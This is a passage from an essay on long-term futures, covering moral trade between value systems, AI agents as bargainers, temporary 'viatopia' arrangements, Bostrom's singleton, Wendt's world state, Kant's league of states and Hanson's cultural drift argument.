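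Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the spread of liberal and democratic values over the past two centuries has possible explanations other than humanity converging on the truth. These values may have spread because a country that held them industrialised first, and a different country might have spread different values. They might also suit economies that depend on educated workers, which advanced AI could make obsolete. Much past progress also came from oppressed groups who campaigned for themselves, but chickens can't do that, and people might design digital minds that never complain.

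Their main argument is that any moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are no such truths, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who came to believe in maximising total happiness would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

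This is a good case against expecting exact agreement. How much that matters depends on whether only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, a premise from an earlier essay in the same series. If many different futures were about equally good, rough agreement would be enough. The comparison with walkers also assumes they have no common landmark, which a believer in moral truth would dispute.

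### Trading across moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement. Suppose some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct moral view and want to devote most of their resources to it. They could still bring about much of what they value by trading with everyone else.

Moral trade is an exchange between parties with different moral views that each party considers a moral improvement. In an example from *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then see the two political donations together as equal to a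 single $500 donation to her campaign, so she gains if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign. Rival cultures spend far larger sums on armies and propaganda that partly cancel out.

Larger gains are possible when groups want different things from the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a good society of a familiar kind and a minority that wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take the other galaxies.

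Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose there are 100 distant galaxies, and the majority owns 90 of them and 90 per cent of the Milky Way. The minority owns the rest. If the majority controlled everything, it would score 100: 90 for the Milky Way and 0.1 for each distant galaxy. The minority gives every galaxy one point, including the Milky Way. Without a deal, the majority scores 81 for its share of the Milky Way and 9 for its distant galaxies, a total of 90, while the minority scores 10.1.

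Now the minority gives up its tenth of the Milky Way in return for 45 distant galaxies. The majority's score rises to 94.5 and the minority's to 55, though neither has persuaded the other. Both would be better off with any trade in which the minority receives between a tenth of a distant galaxy and 90 of them, so its gain could be tiny or enormous depending on how well it bargains.

The opportunity disappears if the majority also values all galaxies equally, because neither group would then gain by swapping. The minority would keep only its original tenth unless the two groups could find a use of resources that both liked. For example, one group might care only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, but each might consider a society with both to be 80 per cent as good as its own ideal. If each group contributed ten galaxies to such a society, both would get 16 points from the combined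 20 galaxies, instead of 10 from using their own separately.

Groups with similar values may have less to offer each other than groups with very different values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who care about worshipping different gods and a third who cares about the environment. Either worshipper can probably strike a better bargain with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship serves both gods. This is a problem for a world in which several universal religions want the same converts.

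Great wealth could make the problem worse. Once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend more on wants that have no limit, such as owning ever more galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess very roughly that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people with unlimited wants. Trade might do little to raise that share.

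Moral trade also requires an unusual kind of trust, about what the other party would have done without the deal. In another of Ord's examples, Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul stops eating meat. Victoria can check whether Paul is keeping to the deal, but she has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A state that received territory for scrapping its missiles might likewise have been about to scrap them to save money. Contracts and penalties can help with broken promises, but not with this uncertainty.

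### How threats could undo the gains

A group that can trade with others can also threaten to do things they fear. In the galaxy example, suppose the minority cares so much about suffering that it would count one galaxy full of misery as −50 points. The majority doesn't mind such a galaxy and would lose only 0.1 points by creating one. By credibly threatening to do so, it could demand up to 50 of the minority's 55 galaxies. That would leave the minority with 5 points, about half of what it had before any deal, even though the majority never carried out the threat.

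Ord describes a milder problem, in which someone starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects little overall harm from this, since people would stop offering to pay if the offers clearly made things worse. The victim of a threat can't avoid harm as easily, because the other side may carry out the threat if the victim refuses to pay.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how trade would turn out if various moral views were correct. Their conclusions depend on whether value has an upper limit, so that a finite amount of resources could achieve nearly all of it, and on how heavily bad things count:

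| If the correct view holds that | and nobody carries out threats | and some threats are carried out |
|---|---|---|
| value has an upper limit, and goods can readily make up for bads | a mostly great future is likely | still likely |
| value has an upper limit, but bads count for much more or goods cannot make up for them | likely | unlikely |
| value has no upper limit | doubtful, unless other groups want compatible things | uncertain at best |

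The middle row is the most worrying, because even a small share of the world's resources, used to carry out threats, could destroy most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help trade by making contracts unbreakable. The same technology could make extortion easier by letting a group bind itself to carry out a threat.

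These arguments support only modest optimism. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and after closer study, he put it between 5 and 10. A viatopia needs at least 50 per cent, so by his own estimate the present world is far from being one.

### Could AI agents do the bargaining?

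Even without threats, people would have to find one another and agree on terms, and trades made for moral reasons are rare today. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send both to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove much of this difficulty. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and the people who breathe its smoke could always find a deal that suited them both, without a regulator imposing one. In practice, the cost of bargaining can prevent a deal. Suppose a factory would gain £1 million by expanding, and 10,000 neighbours would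 each accept £80 to put up with it. A deal would create £200,000 of shared benefit, but if negotiating cost £30 per neighbour, the talks would cost £300,000 and nobody would start them.

Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can bargain with millions of other agents at almost no cost. A delivery lorry's agent could pay a small fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or take another route if that were cheaper. Ten thousand poor residents could instantly form a coalition and quote a polluter a single price. Communities with different values might use these agents to settle thousands of small conflicts that now end in a ban or a feud, and to find partners for moral trades.

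Some values do not fit this system well. Krier suggests taxing people on the price they claim, to stop homeowners from demanding absurd sums. A people that would not sell a sacred mountain at any price would then face a ruinous tax for saying so. Krier would let communities decide some questions by equal votes instead of money, but someone would have to choose which ones, and a small culture could lose the vote.

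Bargaining power could also depend on the quality of one's agent. A reader commenting on the essay on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, objected that a world of contracts for everything might favour the rich, who would have the best agents. Krier suggests that governments could provide everyone with a basic agent, as they provide public defenders. That might work within one country, but no government has the duty or the means to equip a weak culture to bargain with a strong one.

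Krier himself says that agents could not replace the state, because courts have to enforce the contracts and someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen does not want to bargain. He also acknowledges that rulers cannot reliably promise not to abuse their power later, since no one above them can enforce the promise. Rival great powers have the same problem with one another. Easier bargaining could therefore help a plural world run well once it was secure, but something else has to make it secure. This supports agreeing on survival first.

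### Is the waystation neutral?

Rivals will accept a waystation only if it does not favour one of them from the start. Low catastrophic risk comes close to being neutral, though rivals may still disagree about who should give up which weapons. Other items on MacAskill's list favour some cultures over others. A federation of farming villages that lives by religious law may not want abundance or new technology, and may regard an invitation to rethink its values as an attack on its faith. A society in which better arguments win over time suits people who expect to win arguments, but offers little to someone who believes that God has already settled the question.

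Rivals could still agree to a waystation because each expects the later debate to prove it right. Christians, Muslims and secular liberals might all sign for that reason. But at most one of them can be right about how the debate will end, and the others may want to leave once they see they are losing. Rawls called this kind of agreement a modus vivendi, which the parties keep because it is useful to them, and contrasted it with one that each party supports on its own moral grounds. The more each party's support depends on expecting to win, the weaker the agreement becomes as the outcome grows clearer.

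A narrower version of the view would require little beyond protection against catastrophe. More cultures could accept it, but it would do less to improve what came afterwards. One reader of Forethought's essay doubted that people could agree even to hold a productive discussion about the future, arguing that if they could, they would have done so by now.

### Who has power at the start

Moral trade begins from what each side already has. In the galaxy example, the minority could bargain only because it owned a tenth of the Milky Way. A group with nothing to offer, such as a conquered people, would have to rely on others' goodwill. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how much power each party has and on what happens if they reach no agreement. A majority that controls the law could also simply ban something it dislikes, even if a minority values it greatly.

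Krier reaches a similar conclusion about rights. Two neighbours can bargain over noise whether the law gives one the right to make it or the other the right to quiet, but the law determines which of them has to pay. A poor farmer may also accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash immediately. Krier therefore thinks the initial distribution of rights is a constitutional choice that should be made through democratic politics, but no democratic body exists that could make it for the whole world.

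This is why MacAskill cares so much about who holds power when the waiting period begins. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, lists the distribution of power among his key questions about viatopia. MacAskill thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, and that people who seize total power tend to be unusually cruel and seldom have to answer to equals who might change their minds. Spreading power widely makes it more likely that someone with power holds a view worth protecting.

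Waiting also changes who has power. A group that expects to grow has reason to delay a final settlement, while one that expects to shrink has reason to want it now. Even a small growth advantage compounds, so if the reflection lasted for centuries, differences in growth could decide the outcome before the debate ended.

Another argument for settling some things early is that an agreement to divide space fairly may be easier to reach now than after the question has been left open for a long time. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many people today would be content with a share large enough for a very good life, and might readily leave distant galaxies to others. Once they are rich enough to have everything else, they may want those galaxies too.

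### Would a temporary arrangement end?

A waystation has to be stable enough to keep people safe, but not so stable that they can never leave it. MacAskill wants to protect its institutions from being easily overturned, which involves some lock-in. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left later generations to choose many of the outcomes. However, a process can settle outcomes too. The US Constitution gives each state an equal vote in the Senate, and no amendment can take this away from a state without its consent. As a result, small states have had extra influence over later decisions.

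Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes a series of short steps. Once people have developed human-level AI that shares their goals, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to a convention. They would have one month to write a constitution for the new era, covering matters such as who may use the resources of space. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again, repeating this for as long as they needed. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* presents the idea as radical but far more feasible than asking the world to stop and think for centuries.

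Much would depend on what happened if the delegates could not agree by the end of the year. If the old constitution stayed in force, anyone who benefited from it could block changes, and it might become permanent without anyone choosing that. If it lapsed, whoever would do best in a world without rules could demand concessions for renewing it. A second temporary constitution could avoid both problems only if the delegates had agreed beforehand on who would hold power in the meantime. The country that called the convention would also have a large lead in AI, and might prefer to keep that lead.

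For people who mainly want many cultures to last, a permanent viatopia could be a good result, as long as it protected variety and let people leave their communities. MacAskill does not promise that variety would survive the reflection. If better arguments win over time, some cultures will lose their members to others, and he would welcome that if it led to a better future. Another reader of his essay suggested that society should remain a viatopia forever and treat even its best answers as provisional. That would keep more futures open but deny victory to anyone who believed they had already found the right way to live.

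## A single world order or shared morality

A waystation leaves open who will eventually govern the world, and by what values. Some writers think these questions will or should have one answer for everyone. Nick Bostrom argues that only a singleton (a single highest authority) may be able to stop evolution from removing what people value. The political scientist Alexander Wendt expects war and the desire for respect to push rival states into a world state. People who believe in moral progress may hope that bad cultures disappear, even if that leaves the world with less variety.

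### Keeping evolution from going wrong

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that evolution will not necessarily go on producing lives worth living, even though it produced humans who enjoy music, jokes and friendship. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of itself. These pleasures survived because they helped our ancestors reproduce, or at least did little harm. In a different environment, they could become purely a disadvantage.

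Bostrom describes two ways this might happen once people can run their minds on computers and copy them quickly. Minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software that does it better. If the software is not conscious, the world could fill with intelligent activity that nobody experiences. Alternatively, minds that only work could outgrow minds that also make art, talk and play. Humans do these things partly to show others how healthy and clever they are, but future minds could prove their abilities through direct tests.

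Suppose one community reinvests everything it earns and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the rest of the world spends a little on festivals and grows by 2.7 per cent. If the first community starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, it will own half after a little over 1,500 years. A country that taxed its hardest workers to pay for festivals would fall behind countries that did not. A singleton could impose the tax everywhere and so change which way of life grows fastest.

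Controlling evolution is a much bigger job than keeping the peace. An authority that only prevents war can concentrate on weapons and armies, but one that controls evolution would also have to know how fast each community grows and what kinds of mind it creates.

The argument is also conditional. Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that evolution will always move in good directions, but he does not show that it will go badly. Later writers have questioned whether the most expansionist values would win. A slow-growing community that can defend its territory may survive indefinitely, even as its share of the world shrinks.

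Bostrom has other reasons for wanting a good singleton. It could end arms races, stop rivals from wasting the resources of space in a race to claim them, and prevent one group from using a technological lead to take everything. He later added the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology could make mass destruction so easy that preventing it would require exceptionally strong policing.

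He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and better surveillance or AI could take this further, though encryption might work against it. The singleton could be a superintelligent machine rather than a huge bureaucracy, enforcing a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. It could even encourage variety if that served its goals.

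### How war could lead to a world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) bases a similar prediction on conflict between states. He defines a world state as an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics, and even their armies as long as a common authority could command a joint response to an aggressor. He thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole world.

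Today no authority stands above states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Each state has to arm itself against the others. When one develops a better weapon, its rivals have to copy it, so war becomes more destructive over time. But Wendt does not think that fear alone would produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their independence. States may also distrust one another too much to create an authority that would benefit them all.

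He therefore adds a second motive from the philosopher Hegel, the desire for recognition. People want others to accept that they have a standing that limits how anyone may treat them. A master can force a slave to honour him, but gets little satisfaction from the praise of someone whose opinion he considers worthless. People denied recognition also tend to resist, which makes unequal orders hard to maintain. When two parties recognise each other as equals, they begin to see themselves as members of one group.

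Wendt distinguishes "thin" recognition (equal standing under the law) from "thick" recognition (respect for what makes a person or people special). A world state would have to provide only the thin kind. Peoples could keep competing for the thick kind forever, provided they did so peacefully, so his theory allows a great deal of cultural variety.

He describes five stages, each of which responds to a weakness in the one before:

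| Stage | What its members accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; any state may conquer any other | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each state's right to exist, though limited wars remain legitimate | Wars become more costly, and people object to dying in them |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully, and the standing of individuals as well as states | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
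| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | A member can leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | A common authority that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects it to last |

Self-interest can help countries move to collective security. Suppose countries A and B have made peace and no longer guard their shared border. If country C threatens to conquer B, A has a reason to defend B, because otherwise A could soon have a hostile neighbour.

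The last step is harder because great powers would give up the most. Wendt expects individuals and small states to press for it, since they suffer most when the strong do as they please. As destructive weapons spread, these weaker parties could threaten the great powers, and small states could also unite into new great powers. He argues that the great powers would eventually find it safer to accept a common law, and guesses that this will take one or two centuries.

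### Is a world state inevitable?

Wendt uses "inevitable" to mean that the system will get there unless an outside event, such as an asteroid or a plague, prevents it. States may skip stages or slip back for long periods. He cites as evidence an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today. The number rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up, but he argues that peoples will join a larger body willingly only after others have recognised them as separate.

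That reply makes the theory hard to test, since both mergers and break-ups now count in its favour. The number of states has fallen over the long run, but that trend does not have to continue until one is left. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, finds it implausible that consolidation would stop at two powers that balanced each other forever, but his own point about nuclear deterrence explains how it could.

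Many past mergers also united people against a common enemy, and a world state would have none. Wendt suggests that it could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state. That might work for people who remember the violence, but it would probably work less well after a thousand years of peace.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt both neglects human choice and depends on it. Wendt is a founder of constructivism, the school of international relations that emphasises how shared ideas shape the behaviour of states. Shannon thinks that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from the conditions and choices that could make it possible. The objection is strongest at the final stage. Wendt identifies good reasons for great powers to accept a common authority, but rulers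 often ignore good reasons, and one war between great powers could leave no one alive to learn from the mistake.

In 2015 Wendt still called a world state inevitable, but he now thought the moral case for it was an essential part of the explanation. In a democracy, power should answer to the people it affects, yet Iraqis had no say when the United States invaded their country. He argues that Americans would not tolerate an army that killed hundreds of innocent people while retaking a Cleveland neighbourhood from gangs. In a world of liberal democracies, people would feel this contradiction and eventually resolve it by putting all organised violence under common control.

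This argument assumes that liberal democracy has already spread everywhere. A state governed by religious law that has never claimed to answer to foreigners could refuse to do so without contradicting itself. The 2015 version therefore better explains how similar societies might unite than how very different ones would.

In 2003 Wendt also argued that a despotic world state would be unstable, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. But Bostrom warns that surveillance and mind control could let a singleton prevent internal challenges indefinitely. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who might change sides. If machines could do their work, despotism could last even if nearly everyone hated it.

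### Should bad cultures last?

If a world of many cultures became perfectly stable tomorrow, its worst societies would survive along with its best. Ramsahoye thinks this is likely if present conditions extend far into the future, with neither good nor harmful societies able to spread. Ramsahoye objects to permanent variety even in a world of decent societies, though it would be a lesser moral catastrophe there.

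If some cultures are worse than others and people can find out which, a civilisation that keeps learning should abandon the worse ones, so permanent variety would be a sign of failure. Similarly, if half the world's doctors still treated fevers by bleeding patients a thousand years from now, we would suspect that they had stopped learning or that something prevented them from using what they knew.

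The comparison works best for practices that do obvious harm. People could reject slavery, torture and forced marriage and still live as monks, traders or farmers. Musicians have learned a great deal over the centuries without converging on one kind of music. Moral learning may therefore produce agreement on what no society should do, while leaving plenty of disagreement about how best to live. The stronger claim, that everyone will converge on a single morality, is open to the doubts about moral truth that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise.

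Even complete agreement on a principle might not bring peace. Two nations that both believe in putting their own people first can still go to war over a river. Bostrom notes that a singleton could form without any government if all advanced cultures came to accept the same goals. This would require people to want the same outcomes, rather than each wanting their own side to win.

It also matters how a bad practice ends. Ramsahoye gives the example of the British East India Company's ban on sati, the burning of Hindu widows. A strict rule against interference would have protected the practice. But the company could ban it only because it had conquered much of India, and the same power let it do a great deal of harm. Whoever has enough power to remove the worst cultures can also remove good ones, by mistake or for profit. Ramsahoye recognises the dangers of excluding good cultures and including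 bad ones, but says little about how to avoid them.

### Kant's league of free states

In the early fourteenth century, the poet Dante argued that one monarch should rule the whole earth, because a ruler who possessed everything would want nothing more and so would keep lesser kings at peace within their borders. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), sought the same peace without a monarch. He proposed a league of free states whose members would renounce war with one another, though the league would have no power to compel them.

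Each state would first need a republican constitution that required its citizens' consent for any war. Citizens would have to fight and pay for the war, so they would be far more cautious about starting one than a king who could go on enjoying his palaces and hunting. One powerful republic could then form the centre of the league, and other states could gradually join.

Kant gives several reasons not to form a world state. Individuals without a government may force one another to accept one, but states already have their own laws, so they may not be forced in the same way. He also argues that many nations in one state would become a single nation, which would defeat the purpose of securing the rights of each. This second argument is weak as a claim about culture, because India and Switzerland are single states that each contain several peoples with their own languages and customs.

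Kant's more practical objection is that a universal monarchy would be both too weak and too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes his warning that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a "soulless despotism" would finally collapse into anarchy. Modern technology has made it easier to enforce laws across the planet, which reduces the danger of weakness but increases the danger of despotism.

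Kant opposed some kinds of world state, but according to the encyclopedia, his highest ideal remained a world republic of free and equal people, and the league was what he thought states might accept. Scholars disagree about what he feared in a world state. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating one by force. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* replies that a violent beginning would not by itself make a state despotic, since Kant concedes that civil society usually began with violence.

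Kant also answers the moral argument for convergence differently. He forbids states to interfere by force in one another's government, and says a lawless state should serve others as a warning. Good societies can still spread by example, but people trapped in a bad one may wait a very long time. Wendt sees another flaw in Kant's league, which could not lawfully stop a member from leaving and preparing for war.

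### One mistake for the whole world

When one state goes bad, others limit the damage. Bostrom points out that they can take in its emigrants, share their inventions, provide a model for reformers, or overtake or even invade it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this.

Some invented figures show how much the chance of recovery matters. Suppose each independent government has a 10 per cent chance per century of becoming a tyranny, and each tyranny has a 50 per cent chance per century of recovering, thanks partly to outside influence. In the long run, about one government in six will be a tyranny at any time. Now suppose a singleton has only a 1 per cent chance per century of becoming a tyranny, but would never recover. The chance that the whole world is under tyranny reaches one in six after about 1,800 years and one in two after about 6,900.

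The comparison leaves out war. If separate governments also had a 1 per cent chance per century of destroying humanity in a war, the risk of irreversible disaster would be just as large. The choice between one power and many therefore depends on which disaster is more likely, and on whether a less drastic arrangement could prevent both.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might reduce its own risk by maintaining different societies inside it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their objection, critics such as the political philosopher Michael Walzer fear that a world government could be so pervasive that it wiped out distinct cultures, even without intending to. National governments have often done this to regional languages by using one language in schools and public offices.

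Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, even if it worked well later. Rousseau doubted that Europe's rulers would ever form a federation without a revolution, and he thought the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. Bostrom warns against one nation trying to impose a singleton on powerful opponents.

### How much the top level decides

Much of this dispute is about how much the highest authority should control. A shared framework needs an authority to stop its members from conquering one another. If that authority can defeat every challenger and control taxes and territory, it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it leaves religion, work and family life alone. Alexander's UniGov, with its army, its taxes and its ships for new settlers, comes close. Weakening the central army would not necessarily change this, because if all the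 communities reliably joined forces against any rule-breaker, their system of mutual enforcement could itself be the singleton.

The main proposals differ in what they put under common control:

| Proposal | What the top level controls by force | May a community withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's league | Nothing | Yes |
| Wendt's world state | Organised violence | No |
| Alexander's UniGov | War, pollution, the right to leave, some taxes and part of every child's education | No |
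| Bostrom's control of evolution | Which kinds of beings and ways of life grow | No |
| A freely shared morality | Nothing | Yes, but few would want to |

Someone who likes Nozick's framework could therefore accept Wendt's world state, which in the 2015 version would leave education, taxation and culture to separate countries, but reject a singleton that decides what kinds of mind may multiply. Asking whether they support a singleton would hide this difference.

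Kant's supporters and Wendt's can agree that a world authority should deal only with war and still disagree about whether a country may leave. Letting it leave could restart an arms race, but forcing it to stay would take away its last protection if the authority became corrupt. People who agree on a minimal authority may also disagree about whether it should intervene in a cruel community that threatens no one outside. And if Bostrom's fears about evolution are right, an authority that only kept the peace would not stop everything else of value from slowly disappearing.

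It is also unclear what would keep a minimal singleton minimal. A world authority that began by controlling only weapons could later take control of schools, and by definition nobody could stop it. Bostrom replies that a singleton need not expand its powers as human bureaucracies tend to. A machine built only to prevent war might keep to that task forever. But its builders would have to get the design right before giving it power they could not take back. Anyone who doubts that they could has reason to keep several powers strong enough to resist one another, despite the risk of war.

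## Continued competition between cultures

Keeping several powers strong enough to resist one another risks war, but some writers think it also keeps cultures healthy. When many cultures compete, those with harmful customs tend to shrink, and neighbours with better customs take their place. A culture without rivals could go wrong for centuries before anything forced it to change. Robin Hanson argues that the modern world is already going wrong in this way. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a related argument that even fierce competition among machines could preserve variety and cooperation.

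### Selection between whole cultures

Hanson made his argument in a 2024 essay, "Beware Cultural Drift", discussed it on The Jim Rutt Show (*EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, 2024), and has kept developing it since. Cultural drift is his term for change in a culture's values that selection no longer corrects. Selection works on cultures much as it does on species, because customs vary from group to group, people pass them on, and some customs help a group survive and grow.

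Some customs can improve without any group failing. A baker who tries a new recipe risks only her own money, and if it sells, other bakers will copy it. But she cannot change when her neighbours marry or how long their children stay in school. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson gives the example of organ markets, which only Iran permits. Where a norm binds everyone, nobody learns whether a different one would work better. He therefore thinks such norms improve mainly when whole cultures grow or disappear.

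He finds support in biology and business. He says more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as rivers, rainforests and coral reefs, than from large uniform ones, even though fragmented habitats split life into many small species that each have little room to improve internally. Industries with many small firms innovate more overall than industries with a few big ones, although a big firm can spread a good idea internally more easily.

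His interviewer objected that ideas also cross these boundaries, since a finance department may learn more from other firms' finance departments than from its own engineers. Cultures copy each other too, as Japan did when it adopted railways and a parliament without dying out. Where people can see a foreign norm working and adopt it within a lifetime, cultures depend less on selection by failure than the comparison with species suggests.

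### From peasant villages to a world elite

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares a culture's progress to driving a car along a winding road. A driver stays on the road if it bends gently, she can see it clearly and the car responds to the wheel. If enough of these conditions worsen, she will crash, even if no single one of them would have caused it. He thinks four conditions have worsened for cultures since about 1700:

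| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities of about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, with a single world culture among their elites |
| Fate of failing cultures | War, famine and disease destroy them, or neighbours absorb them | Hardly any disappear, though some have fewer children than others |
| Pace of outside change | World population doubles in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
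| Attitude to tradition | People try to live as their parents did | Activists and youth movements try to change how people live |

Nation states did much of the merging of local cultures. In the late nineteenth century, for example, France imposed a common language, common measures and a single market on its peasant regions. High schools then brought together teenagers, who formed youth cultures that set out to change society. Hanson objects that youth movements choose their causes for reasons that have little to do with whether their society will last. He does not object to rapid change itself, since a fast-changing world requires it.

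The number of cultures matters because most random changes do harm. Suppose only one change of norm in a thousand suits new conditions. If 100,000 villages each make one change, about a hundred of them will improve, and those villages can grow or serve as models for the rest. If a single world culture makes one change, it has only a one in a thousand chance of improving.

Hanson wants cultures to differ deeply, in ways that affect which of them survive. Fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* enjoy different films but marry, work and raise children in much the same way, so the same mistake would harm both groups equally. If one group took a vow of celibacy, that difference would affect which group survived. Hanson's evidence that deep differences are disappearing comes largely from his impression of the elites he meets, rather than from surveys of what people value.

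### Low fertility as a symptom

Falling birth rates are Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong. He attributes them to about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the attention parents now feel they owe each child. Because so many trends lower birth rates, he suspects a fault in cultural evolution itself. He is less sure about other possible symptoms, such as mental illness, drug addiction, over-complex law and excessive spending on schools and medicine.

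Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, with innovation slowing almost to a halt. Small religious groups that avoid this decline would keep growing. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled every twenty years for over a century. At that rate, there would be about 410 million Amish in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. Hanson compares the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) to the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire by growing at a similar rate.

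Hanson expects the winners to become rich and peaceful, merge into a new monoculture and begin to drift too. History would then follow one of the endless cycles that Baumann's model allows.

Low fertility is weaker evidence that a culture is failing than it seems, because a culture can also spread through converts. The low-fertility culture of the world's elites has gained a great many. Someone who has one child but persuades ten strangers to live as she does has helped her culture spread, even if her genes become rarer.

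Hanson can reply that such a culture depends on other people having the children it recruits. Suppose it has 800 million adults, who will raise only 500 million children. To maintain its numbers, it must recruit 300 million young people from elsewhere. It can do this while other cultures are raising billions of children, but not once it has converted nearly everyone. Low fertility may therefore suit a culture while it is spreading but become a serious weakness once it dominates.

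The same reasoning casts doubt on a future in which the Amish fill the world. They live in a society that defends them, buys their goods and sells them land, and those advantages would shrink if they became the majority. Hanson's interviewer also pointed out that people leave strict groups. In Israel, progressively less religious communities surround the Haredim, and the interviewer suggested that the strictest families could keep replenishing them indefinitely. European cities survived in a similar way for centuries, because migrants from the countryside made up for the cities' many deaths. Hanson answered that a large, attractive civilisation can draw people away from strict groups, but once it has shrunk, those who leave will have no such civilisation to join.

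The link between population and innovation is also disputed. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objected that technological progress is plainly not proportional to population, and another replied that the best models and data do show innovation falling as population falls. Even if the reply is right about the past, the link would weaken if machines did most research. Hanson now allows that drift might end soon after AIs replace people throughout the economy, because competition already shapes most AI, but that would do little to help human cultures survive.

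### Do civilisations decay from within?

Hanson gives a more general version of the argument in *Civs Rot*, based on a pattern he sees in the rise and fall of civilisations. A region is typically poor, divided and stable before a great civilisation, then rich, united and rising, then rich, united and falling, and finally poor, divided and stable again. Since growth turns negative while wealth and unity are still high, he infers that something else, which he calls "culture", must have worsened first. He also infers that poverty and division help culture to recover.

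A reader replied with an example from ecology. In the standard model of predators and prey, predators multiply until they have eaten most of their food, then suddenly starve. Their numbers rise and crash repeatedly, although the animals themselves haven't changed. A civilisation could similarly outgrow its farmland or water supply while its people kept their old virtues. Hanson's pattern therefore does not by itself show that culture decayed first.

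Other work on collapse gives his view mixed support. *Mapping out collapse research* reports that scholars now regard explanations based on decadence, such as Oswald Spengler's, as too simple. A paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard emphasises climate change, mass migration, pandemics and new methods of war. However, a study led by Marten Scheffer, as described by Washington State University, found that the risk of a pre-modern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This fits the idea that something inside states wears out, but it need not be their culture. Chinese culture, for example, survived the fall of every dynasty, though dynasties seldom lasted more than 300 years.

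### Whether what lasts is good

Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it helps its members survive and multiply. He tells readers who care about other goals that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs to have descendants. This is a good reason to want a culture to be adaptive enough to survive, but it does not show that a more adaptive culture is better. For example, a state may become safer from invasion by building nuclear weapons, even if the world becomes more dangerous as other states do the same.

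Hanson recognises this difference. He values open inquiry more than anything else in modern culture, and he fears that the Amish or the Haredim would discard it, along with democracy and equality between the sexes. He advises people to choose the few things they care about most and combine them with customs that will help those things last. But if selection is strong, any part of this combination that hinders the culture more than it helps will tend to disappear. The monks in the opening example might keep their contemplation for thousands of years if it also made them good doctors, but might lose it if it only took up their time.

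One of Hanson's candidate remedies shows how far what is adaptive can differ from what is good. He suggests that if for-profit orphanages could sell the children they raised once they turned 18, they would produce a great many children and experiment with better ways of raising them. He says most people hate the idea and it is not his favourite solution, but he thinks it belongs on the list. His interviewer said he feared capitalism more than government. Hanson was not convinced, when asked, that capitalism would preserve open inquiry.

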